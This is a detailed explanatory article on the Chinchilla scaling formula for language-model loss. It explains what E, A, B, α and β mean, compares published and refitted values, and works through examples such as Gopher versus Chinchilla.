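# The Chinchilla scaling formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β: what each coefficient means and how to use it

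## What the formula predicts and the quantities in it

The Chinchilla scaling formula is an equation for estimating how well a language model will predict text at the end of its training. It takes two inputs, the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens in its training text (D), and gives one output, the loss (L):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to the results of more than 400 models at DeepMind. It is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model the team then trained to test its conclusions. People mostly use the formula for planning. A lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know beforehand how big to make the model (N) and how much text to train it on (D). The planner chooses N and D, but someone must estimate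 the other five values, E, A, B, α and β, from finished training runs.

### Loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are the units of text the model processes, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports about 1.4 tokens per word in its web text, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

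Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next word in the training text is "all", the loss on that token is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the next word is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. The calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the other three words. Averaging this loss over all the tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which is the L of the formula. A model that always put probability 1 on the right token would have a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8.

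Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, e^L, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. A loss of 2.53 nats per token is 3.65 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 12.6. A drop of 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by about 10% whatever the starting loss, which makes small differences in loss easier to interpret.

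The loss is per token, and tokens differ between models. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. Losses are directly comparable only if they are measured with the same tokenizer on the same text.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, most parameters are in the weight matrices. Others are in the embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Hoffmann and colleagues count the embeddings in N, but Kaplan and colleagues leave them out because models of different depths then fall on a single curve.

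Whether N includes the embedding parameters matters for small models but hardly matters for large ones. Using the approximation from Kaplan and colleagues, a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.47 billion parameters outside the embeddings and 80 million in its token embeddings. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the embeddings and 6.4 million in them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) mentions this counting rule in connection with later attempts to explain why the Kaplan and Chinchilla teams gave conflicting advice about compute budgets.

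D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and the formula assumes that the model sees each token only once. Since every token is then new to the model when its loss is computed, the training loss also measures how well the model predicts new text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use the smoothed training loss as their estimate of test loss.

N and D together fix the cost of training. The usual estimate of compute (C), in floating-point operations or FLOP, is

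C ≈ 6ND

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, counts the operations in training one matrix at a time. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed. For every matrix product in the forward pass, it needs two of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs to compute its own gradients. The backward pass therefore takes 4 operations per parameter per token, bringing the total to 6. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens uses 6 × 10^9 × 2×10^10 = 1.2×10^20 FLOP.

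The 6ND rule leaves out the attention mechanism's comparisons between each token and the others in its context, which take more compute as the context grows. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this compute to the rest as the context length divided by eight times the model's width. For a width of 8,192, the ratio is about 3% at a context of 2,048 tokens and reaches 100% at about 65,000 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also did the full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The rule assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its blocks, so using its total parameter count as N overstates the compute.

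### Power laws and the five fitted numbers

A/N^α and B/D^β are power laws. A quantity y follows a power law in x if y = k/x^p, where k and p are constants. Doubling x always divides y by 2^p. With p = 0.35, each doubling reduces y by about 22%, whether x goes from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Taking logarithms gives log y = log k − p log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −p on a plot with logarithmic axes.

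The formula has five fitted numbers. E is a constant, measured in nats per token. A scales the model-size term, and the exponent α sets how fast that term falls as N grows. B scales the data term, and the exponent β sets how fast it falls as D grows.

Two sets of values are in circulation. The published fit, from the 2022 paper, is E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a figure in that paper, found that the published values described it badly, and estimated them again. Their refit is

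L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The worked examples use the refit because it describes the reconstructed data better. For the billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53 nats.

The constant E changes how the curve looks on a logarithmic plot. Suppose data were unlimited, so that the data term vanished and only N mattered:

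| N | Model-size term, A/N^α | Loss, E + A/N^α | Slope of log loss to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.796 | 2.613 | −0.080 |
| 10^9 | 0.357 | 2.174 | −0.041 |
| 10^10 | 0.160 | 1.978 | −0.020 |
| 10^11 | 0.072 | 1.889 | −0.009 |
| 10^12 | 0.032 | 1.850 | |

The slope of the whole loss roughly halves with every tenfold increase in N, so the plotted line flattens out. Subtracting 1.8172 from each loss leaves only the second column, whose slope is −0.348 in every row because log(L − E) = log A − α log N. The test for a power law plus a constant is whether subtracting the right constant makes the line straight.

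### The forms that came before

The equation's form predates the work of DeepMind's team. Earlier groups had tried several forms, which differed in whether they included a constant and in how they combined model size with data.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models on increasingly large subsets of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Error fell as a power law of dataset size in all four. For language models the exponents were small, about 0.06 to 0.09, where theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. For a translation model of fixed size, the results fitted a power law plus a constant, which represents the error left once the model has run out of capacity. The team also expected a minimum error that no model could get below, though none of their real applications had reached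 it.

What was missing was a single equation for both quantities. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, got there by thinking about the limits. With the data held fixed, a growing model improves and then levels off at an error that depends on the amount of data. With the model held fixed, more data does the same, and the error levels off at a value that depends on model size. A simple function with both properties is a sum:

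error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c∞

Here n is the size of the dataset and m the size of the model. The formula has the same form as Chinchilla's, except that α is the exponent for data and β the exponent for model size. The paper also adds a component to cover models that do no better than guessing because they are too small or have too little data. Its tests were small by later standards, with language models of at most 41 million parameters (excluding word embeddings) and 100 million words of text. On ImageNet and WikiText-103, a fit to models with up to a sixteenth of the full size and an eighth of the full data predicted the full-scale results with an average error under 5%.

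Kaplan and colleagues went a different way a few months later:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fits its equation with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4×10^13 and D_c = 1.8×10^13. If D grows without limit, the equation reduces to (N_c/N)^0.076, a power law in model size. If N grows without limit, it reduces to (D_c/D)^0.103. When both are finite, the outer exponent makes the benefit of more data depend on model size, unlike in Chinchilla's sum. D also has a slightly different meaning here. It is the size of the text collection, which training may go through several times.

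The formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" has no constant term like Chinchilla's E. The researchers wanted a form in which changing the tokenizer would rescale the whole loss, and they saw no sign of the loss levelling off in their data. They knew it eventually had to, since nobody can predict natural language perfectly.

Kaplan's exponent for model size is 0.076 and Chinchilla's is 0.348, mostly because Kaplan's formula has no constant term. Kaplan's exponent therefore describes the whole loss, which falls by about 5% when N doubles. Chinchilla's describes only the model-size term, which falls by 21%. For a billion-parameter model with unlimited data, that 21% is 0.077 nats out of a total loss of 2.174, or 3.5%. In general, the slope of the whole loss on a log-log plot is α multiplied by the model-size term's share of the loss. That share is 22% at about 360 million parameters,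 where the slope is 0.348 × 0.22, or about 0.076, which matches Kaplan's exponent. So the larger exponent is not evidence that scaling works four times better than people thought in 2020.

The match does not extend to small models, though. At a million parameters, the Chinchilla formula implies a slope of about 0.24 for the whole loss, steeper than anything Kaplan and colleagues found in their small models. They trained on different text and left embeddings out of their parameter counts, and a million parameters is far below the smallest model in the Chinchilla fit.

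Many of the same OpenAI researchers soon added a constant. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α to models of images, video and mathematics problems, where x is model size or compute. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the power-law part the reducible loss, and both terms are still in use. When they subtracted the constant, their curves for loss against compute became straight lines, even where the reducible loss was much smaller than the irreducible loss. They fitted text without a constant because even the largest language models of the day did not allow a meaningful estimate of it. The constant also affected the exponents for model size, which were between 0.13 and 0.24 in the fits that included it and between 0.037 and 0.070 in the fits for text, though different kinds of data could account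 for some of that gap.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues returned to a plain sum with a constant term, E, and estimated its value. This changed predictions little within the range of existing models. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post written two months later, rewrote Kaplan's and Chinchilla's laws as functions of compute alone. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's law gives a loss of 2.35 nats and Chinchilla's gives 2.34. At 10^24 they give 1.66 and 1.91, and at 10^30, far beyond any data, 0.83 and 1.72. The predictions diverge because Kaplan's curve falls toward zero while Chinchilla's levels off at E.

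The choice between a sum and a coupled form is still open. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, raises the sum of the model-size and data terms to a power k, giving E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k. With k = 1 this is Chinchilla's formula, and any other value brings back an interaction between model size and data. The extra exponent typically cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The plain sum erred mainly for small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on very little. Within the range of the runs used for fitting, its average error was only about 0.8%.

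## Reading E: the loss that more parameters and data cannot remove

E is the loss that remains as N and D grow without limit and the other two terms approach zero. It also makes up most of the loss of any large model. The refit predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and E is 92% of that total.

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". The "should" is warranted because nobody can measure that entropy exactly. The fitted E is an estimate from a few hundred training runs, all of which ended with a loss above E.

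### The three predictors behind the three terms

An appendix to the 2022 paper derives the formula by comparing three predictors. If f(x)_y is the probability that a predictor f gives to the next token y after the preceding tokens x, its expected loss is

L(f) = −𝔼[log f(x)_y]

where 𝔼 means the average over all text of the kind the model trains on, and has nothing to do with the constant E. In the paper this equation lacks its minus sign. Without it, the "best" predictor would be the one that gave the true next token the lowest probability, so the omission is a slip.

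The three predictors are:

- f*, the best possible predictor of any kind, with no limit on its size
- f_N, the best predictor that a transformer with N parameters could be, if someone could set its weights with full knowledge of the text distribution
- f̄_{N,D}, the transformer that actually comes out of one pass over D tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues then split the loss of the trained model:

L(N, D) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f̄_{N,D}) − L(f_N)]

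Everything on the right cancels except L(f̄_{N,D}), so the equation holds for any model. E represents the first term, L(f*). The model-size term A/N^α represents the first bracket, the added loss from having only N parameters. The data term B/D^β represents the second bracket, the added loss from training on a finite sample in a finite number of steps. The second bracket could also depend on N, since it is measured relative to f_N, but "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" assumes that it depends on D alone.

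### Why the best predictor still has a loss

Take the words "At the café she ordered a cup of". Suppose that in all the text where they occur, the next word is "coffee" half the time, "tea" 30% of the time and "cocoa" 20% of the time. The best a predictor can do is to give the three words exactly those probabilities. Its average loss is then

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats

The entropy of the next word is 1.03 nats. A model that gives each of the three drinks a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of 1.10 nats. An overconfident model that gives "coffee" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a loss of 1.26. Training can remove the excess of 0.07 or 0.23 nats, but not the remaining 1.03, because the preceding words don't determine which drink she ordered.

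The same split holds for any model on any text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states it as an exact identity in which the loss equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. That divergence is the excess from the example, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. L(f*) is the entropy averaged over every position in the text. Some positions contribute almost nothing, such as the word after "Once upon a", and others contribute several nats, such as the first word of a new chapter.

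Context changes the entropy. If an earlier page mentioned that coffee keeps her awake, the true probabilities might be 60% for tea and 40% for cocoa, and the entropy would drop to 0.67 nats. So even an ideal predictor's loss depends on how much earlier text it receives. Hoffmann and colleagues include this limit in their derivation as a maximum sequence length.

### From the ideal quantity to the fitted number

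The fitted E is an intercept, found by extending the loss curves past the last data point to where they would level out. In the figure from which Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the DeepMind runs, the loss scale starts at 2.00 nats, so an E of 1.82 is below every loss DeepMind observed. E equals the entropy of the text only if the curves keep the same shape beyond the observed range and transformers can get arbitrarily close to the best possible predictor.

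Neither condition is certain. If an architecture could never learn some pattern in the text, its loss would level off above the entropy, and a better architecture would have a lower E. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) works out when this would happen and looks for it in training runs. It finds no clear evidence that architecture changes E, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule the effect out.

Limited computing power can also make data unpredictable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom number generator. A short program and a secret seed completely determine its output, yet no feasible computation can tell it from real randomness. Web text contains hashes and randomly generated keys, and any practical model's loss on them is as high as on truly random characters.

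E also depends on the dataset. On the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss at 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code, 0.667 on filtered web pages and 1.111 on mathematics problems. Unless a model has memorised the text, its average loss can't be lower than the text's entropy. The floor for that code is therefore at most 0.337, about half of Chinchilla's loss on the web pages.

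*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measures how well four open models predict text as the amount of preceding text they can use increases. In web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, far beyond the 100 or so after which Claude Shannon had thought more context would stop helping. In poetry, the loss did seem to level off. A longer context window therefore lowers E, at least on web text.

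### The refit's E in other units

An E of 1.8172 nats per token is a perplexity of about 6.2, or 2.62 bits per token.

To compare values across tokenizers, one has to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats / ln 2)

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports the average number of bytes per token for DeepMind's 32,000-token vocabulary as 4.18 to 4.43 for various kinds of prose and 2.07 for code. Weighted by the mix of sources in Chinchilla's training data, the average is about 4.18. If the scaling runs also averaged 4.18 bytes per token, an E of 2.62 bits per token is 2.62/4.18, or about 0.63 bits per byte. The published value of 1.69 nats per token converts to 0.58 bits per byte.

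As a rough check, the refit predicts a loss of 1.974 nats for Chinchilla. That converts to 0.68 bits per byte, close to the 0.667 that the team measured on web pages.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the same formula to the Chinchilla runs and to those of Farseer, another family of models, and got an E of 1.762 for Chinchilla and 1.542 for Farseer. Farseer's E may be lower because its text is more predictable or because its tokens are shorter. We can't tell which from these two values without knowing the bytes per token.

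### Why estimates from the same runs disagree

Even fits to the DeepMind runs alone have produced several values of E. Besiroglu and colleagues refit the data and estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The published value of 1.69 is about four standard errors below that because the original optimiser stopped too early.

Liu and Gore argue on theoretical grounds that both exponents are exactly 1/3. With the exponents fixed at that value, they got E = 1.762 ± 0.003. When they split the model-size term into separate width and depth terms, they got E = 1.785 ± 0.006. These error bars are five to ten times narrower than the refit's, but the two values differ by 0.023, several times either error bar. The error bars are valid only if the assumed exponents and form are right, so an uncertainty of a few hundredths of a nat is more believable.

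The disagreement arises because each run measures only the sum of the three terms. With a larger β, the data term falls faster and less of it remains at the largest D in the dataset, so E must be higher to match the observed losses. Between the published fit and the refit, β rose from 0.285 to 0.366 and E rose with it.

The table shows the effect when parameters are unlimited, so only E and the data term remain. It uses unrounded values for the published fit because rounding β distorts the fit's predictions.

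| D | Data term, published | Loss, published | Data term, refit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.581 | 2.275 | 0.458 | 2.276 |
| 10^11 | 0.302 | 1.995 | 0.197 | 2.015 |
| 10^12 | 0.157 | 1.850 | 0.085 | 1.902 |
| 10^13 | 0.081 | 1.775 | 0.037 | 1.854 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.693 | 0 | 1.817 |

At 10 billion tokens the two fits agree to within a thousandth of a nat, but they divide the loss differently between E and the data term. The DeepMind runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and in most of that range the fits are hard to tell apart. With unlimited data they differ by 0.124 nats.

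Other groups have had the same problem. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the Chinchilla formula to models that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. With 136 data points, E could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in how well the formula fitted, because changes in β compensated. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated a fit on independent samples of 128 small language models each. The curves were similar near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely, and the team concluded that such estimates aren't reliable until the loss visibly begins to level off. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied a simpler case with one power law and mapped all the combinations of E, coefficient and exponent that fit nearly as well as the best one. These combinations form a long, curved band,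 and fits that match the runs equally well can give very different predictions for larger models.

### When an error in E matters

An error of 0.03 nats in E is harmless for most current uses. It is about 1% of the loss of the billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and about 4% of its reducible loss. E cancels out when comparing two ways of allocating the same budget, because it adds the same amount to both losses. It affects the comparison only indirectly, through the exponents that were fitted along with it.

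The same error in E becomes a larger share of the reducible loss as a model's loss approaches E. For Chinchilla, an error of 0.03 nats is 19% of the reducible loss. With unlimited parameters, reaching a loss of 1.85 would take 1 trillion tokens under the published fit in the table and 13.5 trillion under the refit. Reaching 1.80 would take 3.9 trillion tokens under the published fit, but no amount of data would be enough under the refit, because its E is above 1.80.

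Uncertainty in E can reverse a comparison between designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise a layer's inputs before each block of computation with transformers that normalise afterwards. Normalising first did better at every size they tested. When they fitted a separate E for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, so normalising afterwards was predicted to do better at larger sizes. The curves did not cross when both designs shared one E. A shared E seems better justified, since both designs were predicting the same text.

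### Estimates that do not come from a scaling formula

If E is close to the entropy of text, other ways of measuring that entropy should give similar values. The oldest is Shannon's guessing game, in which people guess the next character of a passage. It gave about 1 bit per character for printed English. Chinchilla reaches 0.667 bits per byte on web pages, and an English character is nearly always one byte, so the entropy of such text must be lower than Shannon's figure.

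*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the entropy of human prose at 0.77 bits per character by counting which characters follow each recurring string, without using human guessers or language models. The count used text stripped of capitals, digits and punctuation, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with bits per byte. Counting recurring strings also misses most of the long-range structure that Scheibner and colleagues found.

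*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more unusual approach and models a text as a tree. The text splits into at most K chunks of meaning, and each chunk splits again until only single tokens remain. If every way of splitting is equally likely, the entropy of the tree grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends only on K. For K = 4, the rate is about 2.5 nats per token, compared with an average loss of 2.56 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from Reddit.

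The close match may be partly luck. The tree records where a text divides but not which words fill the pieces, so there is no obvious reason for the two numbers to be equal. The choice of K = 4 also depends partly on how language models divided the stories. And 2.56 is one model's loss on fiction, which is only an upper bound on the entropy.

The most recent estimate also relies on language models, but on far more of them. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured 77 public checkpoints on web text from August 2026, too recent for most of them to have been trained on. They use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats (0.38 to 0.48 bits). At 4.18 bytes per token, that range spans 0.31 nats per token, ten times the refit's standard error.

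These figures run from just under half a bit to one bit per character, and the refit's 0.63 bits per byte is in the middle. They make it plausible that E measures something close to the entropy of text, but they are much too rough for choosing between 1.69 and 1.82 as values of E.

### What the floor implies about ability

E is a property of the text rather than a limit on models' abilities, and a model that reached it would be extraordinarily capable. After "The prime factors of 8051 are", the best possible predictor puts nearly all its probability on 83, which requires factoring the number. To reach E, a model would need to do the equivalent for every calculation, chess game and computer program whose continuation follows from the context. It would also reproduce people's mistakes as often as people make them, so minimizing loss doesn't quite amount to answering correctly.

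The text's entropy also doesn't limit what a model can learn by other means. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and its own games, without human data. They also argue that a model can learn more than the process that generated its data. For example, in Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer without the computing power to apply the rules exactly has to learn about the moving shapes that emerge, which aren't part of the rules.

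Small falls in loss can come with large gains in ability. The refit predicts a loss of 2.000 nats for Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a drop of 1.3%. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a drop of about 3.5% on the Pile's web pages, from 0.691 to 0.667 bits per byte. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

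Because the loss is an average over all tokens, a large improvement on a few of them barely changes it. Suppose only one token in a hundred tests a certain kind of knowledge, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by 0.01 × ln 9, or 0.022 nats. That drop is barely visible on a graph of the loss, even though it is the difference between failing and passing an exam on that knowledge. A comment under *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* mentions a related result from Henighan and colleagues, who found that classifiers made by fine-tuning generative models kept improving as the loss approached its constant.

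Loss is still a good indicator of ability when the training data stay the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots benchmark results against bits per byte, and runs that differ in size and in how they stretch limited data all fall on one curve. Lourie and colleagues rely on a similar relationship between loss and benchmark results, but warn that it doesn't hold when the data change. Even where loss is flattening out, a small further drop can come with a large gain in test scores.

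Entropy sets a hard limit on tasks with a subjective part, such as predicting which of two drafts a particular manager will prefer, where the right answer doesn't follow from the information given. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that no amount of scaling or added context is enough when such a task requires a loss below its own entropy, and that the remedy is to remove the subjective part from the model's task. The entropy here is that of the task's answers, and it may be far higher or lower than the E of a fit to general text.

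## Reading the model-size and data terms: the exponents and the coefficients

The model-size term, A/N^α, is the predicted loss above E for a model with N parameters and unlimited training data. The data term, B/D^β, is the predicted loss above E for a model of unlimited size trained on D tokens. Because the formula adds the two terms, going from 20 to 40 billion tokens cuts the predicted loss by 0.080 nats whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion.

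### What a doubling buys

In the refit, each doubling of N multiplies the model-size term by 2^−α, or about 0.79, and each doubling of D multiplies the data term by 2^−β, or about 0.78.

Multiplying N by k multiplies the model-size term by k^−α, so halving the term requires k = 2^(1/α). Halving the model-size term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as many tokens.

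| Exponent | Share of the term left after a doubling | Growth that halves the term | Growth that removes 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 71% | 4.0× | 100× |
| 0.366 (refit β) | 78% | 6.7× | 540× |
| 0.348 (refit α) | 79% | 7.3× | 750× |
| 0.285 (published β) | 82% | 11.4× | 3,200× |

Each halving of the model-size term requires multiplying the parameter count by the same factor, but lowers the loss by half as much as the previous halving. Going from 1 billion to 7.3 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.179 nats, while going from 7.3 billion to 54 billion lowers it by only 0.089.

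A small difference between exponents has little effect over one doubling but compounds over many. After a thousandfold increase in data, the data term falls to 14% of its original value with the published β and to 8% with the refit's β.

### Why A and B mean little on their own

A is the value of A/N^α for a model with one parameter (N = 1), and it has no physical meaning. The refit predicts a loss of more than 480 nats for such a model, although guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens of DeepMind's vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.4. Even with unlimited data, the formula predicts a higher loss than uniform guessing for any model below about 110,000 parameters. The smallest models in the fit had about 70 million, so A is an extrapolation across nearly eight orders of magnitude.

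A more readable version puts the coefficient inside the power:

A/N^α = (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ = A^(1/α)

The model-size term A/N^α can be written as (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ = A^(1/α) is the model size at which the term equals one nat. In the refit, N₀ is 482.01^(1/0.3478), or about 52 million parameters. For the data term, D₀ = B^(1/β) is about 1.2 billion tokens. Both values are just below the range of the DeepMind runs. A model 100 times larger than N₀ has a model-size term of 100^−0.3478, or 0.20 nats. Kaplan's formula already had this shape, with N_c and D_c in place of N₀ and D₀.

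The value of A depends on the units. If N is in billions of parameters, A falls from 482 to 0.357, while α stays the same and N₀ is still 52 million parameters. But N₀ does depend on the unit of loss. With loss in bits and N in single parameters, A is 695, and the term equals one bit at about 149 million parameters. A different tokenizer also changes N₀, because it changes the loss per token.

A also depends on α. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the model-size term is a straight line, and A is its height at N = 1, far to the left of all the data. Tilting the line slightly around a point within the data therefore changes A a lot. If the term at a billion parameters stays at 0.357 nats, raising α by 0.01 multiplies A by (10^9)^0.01, or 1.23.

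Three fits to the DeepMind runs show the effect:

| Fit | A | α | N₀ | B | β | D₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, unrounded | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 49 million | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.49 billion |
| Refit | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 52 million | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 1.19 billion |
| Liu and Gore, exponents fixed at 1/3 | 374 | 0.3333 | 52 million | 1,076 | 0.3333 | 1.25 billion |

B differs fivefold between the first two rows, but D₀ differs by only about a quarter. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. An error of 0.02 in β could explain most of that uncertainty, because keeping B/D^β the same at 10 billion tokens would then change B by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. When they tested each parameter separately, E and β differed significantly from the published values, but B did not, despite the fivefold difference.

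When two fits have different exponents, the one with the larger coefficient can have the smaller term. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on web text and got B = 20,094 with β = 0.503. At a billion tokens, their data term is 0.60 nats, compared with 1.06 in the refit, even though their B is almost ten times as large. Their D₀ is only about 360 million tokens.

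Two values of A can be compared directly when the fits share α, the units, the tokenizer and the text. Their ratio then equals the ratio of the two model-size terms at every model size, so a lower A can give a fixed-factor saving.

### Chinchilla and Gopher, term by term

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used roughly the same compute in different ways. Putting their sizes into the refit gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
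|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Model-size term | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which multiplies the model-size term by 4^0.3478 ≈ 1.62 and adds 0.031 nats to the predicted loss. It trained on 4.67 times as much text, which divides the data term by 1.76 and subtracts 0.057 nats. Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's.

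The data term accounts for 72% of Gopher's reducible loss. Doubling Gopher's training text would lower its loss by 0.030 nats, compared with 0.011 for doubling its parameters. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.949, only 0.025 nats lower than Chinchilla's.

By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, but the extra compute explains little of its gain over Gopher. If Chinchilla had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which would have made the compute budgets equal, its predicted loss would still be only 1.978.

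The two fits agree on which model is better but not on how much better it is. The unrounded published fit gives data terms of 0.221 for Gopher and 0.142 for Chinchilla, and a total gap of 0.046 nats. Both fits predict a smaller gap than DeepMind measured on web pages, which was about 0.07 nats per token at 4.18 bytes per token. One possible reason is that DeepMind trained Gopher with Adam and Chinchilla with AdamW, which Hoffmann and colleagues found gave lower losses in smaller models. The formula has no term for the optimiser, so the gap it predicts depends only on N and D.

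### The exponents DeepMind expected

Hoffmann and colleagues cite the nearest theoretical results available in 2022, one for each term, which suggested exponents of 1/2. For two-layer networks, the error from having only N parameters should fall as 1/N^(1/2). For methods that learn in small steps from random samples, the error should fall no faster than 1/D^(1/2), however many parameters there are. With exponents of 1/2, quadrupling the parameters or data would halve the corresponding term.

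"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and says that future models and training methods should try to raise both. Neither theoretical result explains these values. The one for α covers two-layer networks, and transformers are usually much deeper. The one for β limits how fast the loss can fall as data grows, so a slower fall is consistent with it but doesn't follow from it.

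### Exponents from patterns in the text

The most common explanation is that the loss follows a power law because the text does. By Zipf's law, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are very common and many are rare.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the idea to everything a model has to learn. They suppose that this knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. One quantum might be a fact and another the ability to continue a numbered list. The argument has four steps:

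1. Rank the quanta by how often the text calls for them, and suppose that the k-th has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).
2. A model learns the most frequent ones first. After it has learned n of them, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the others, which is roughly n^−α.
3. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N. The model-size term then falls as N^−α.
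4. If a model must see each quantum a certain number of times to learn it, D tokens are enough for about D^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The data term then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

The last two steps give a testable relation, β = α/(α+1).

The mechanism works in an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law. Networks solved each puzzle suddenly, at a particular network size or amount of data, while the average loss fell smoothly. With larger α, the loss often fell more steeply per training step than the theory predicted.

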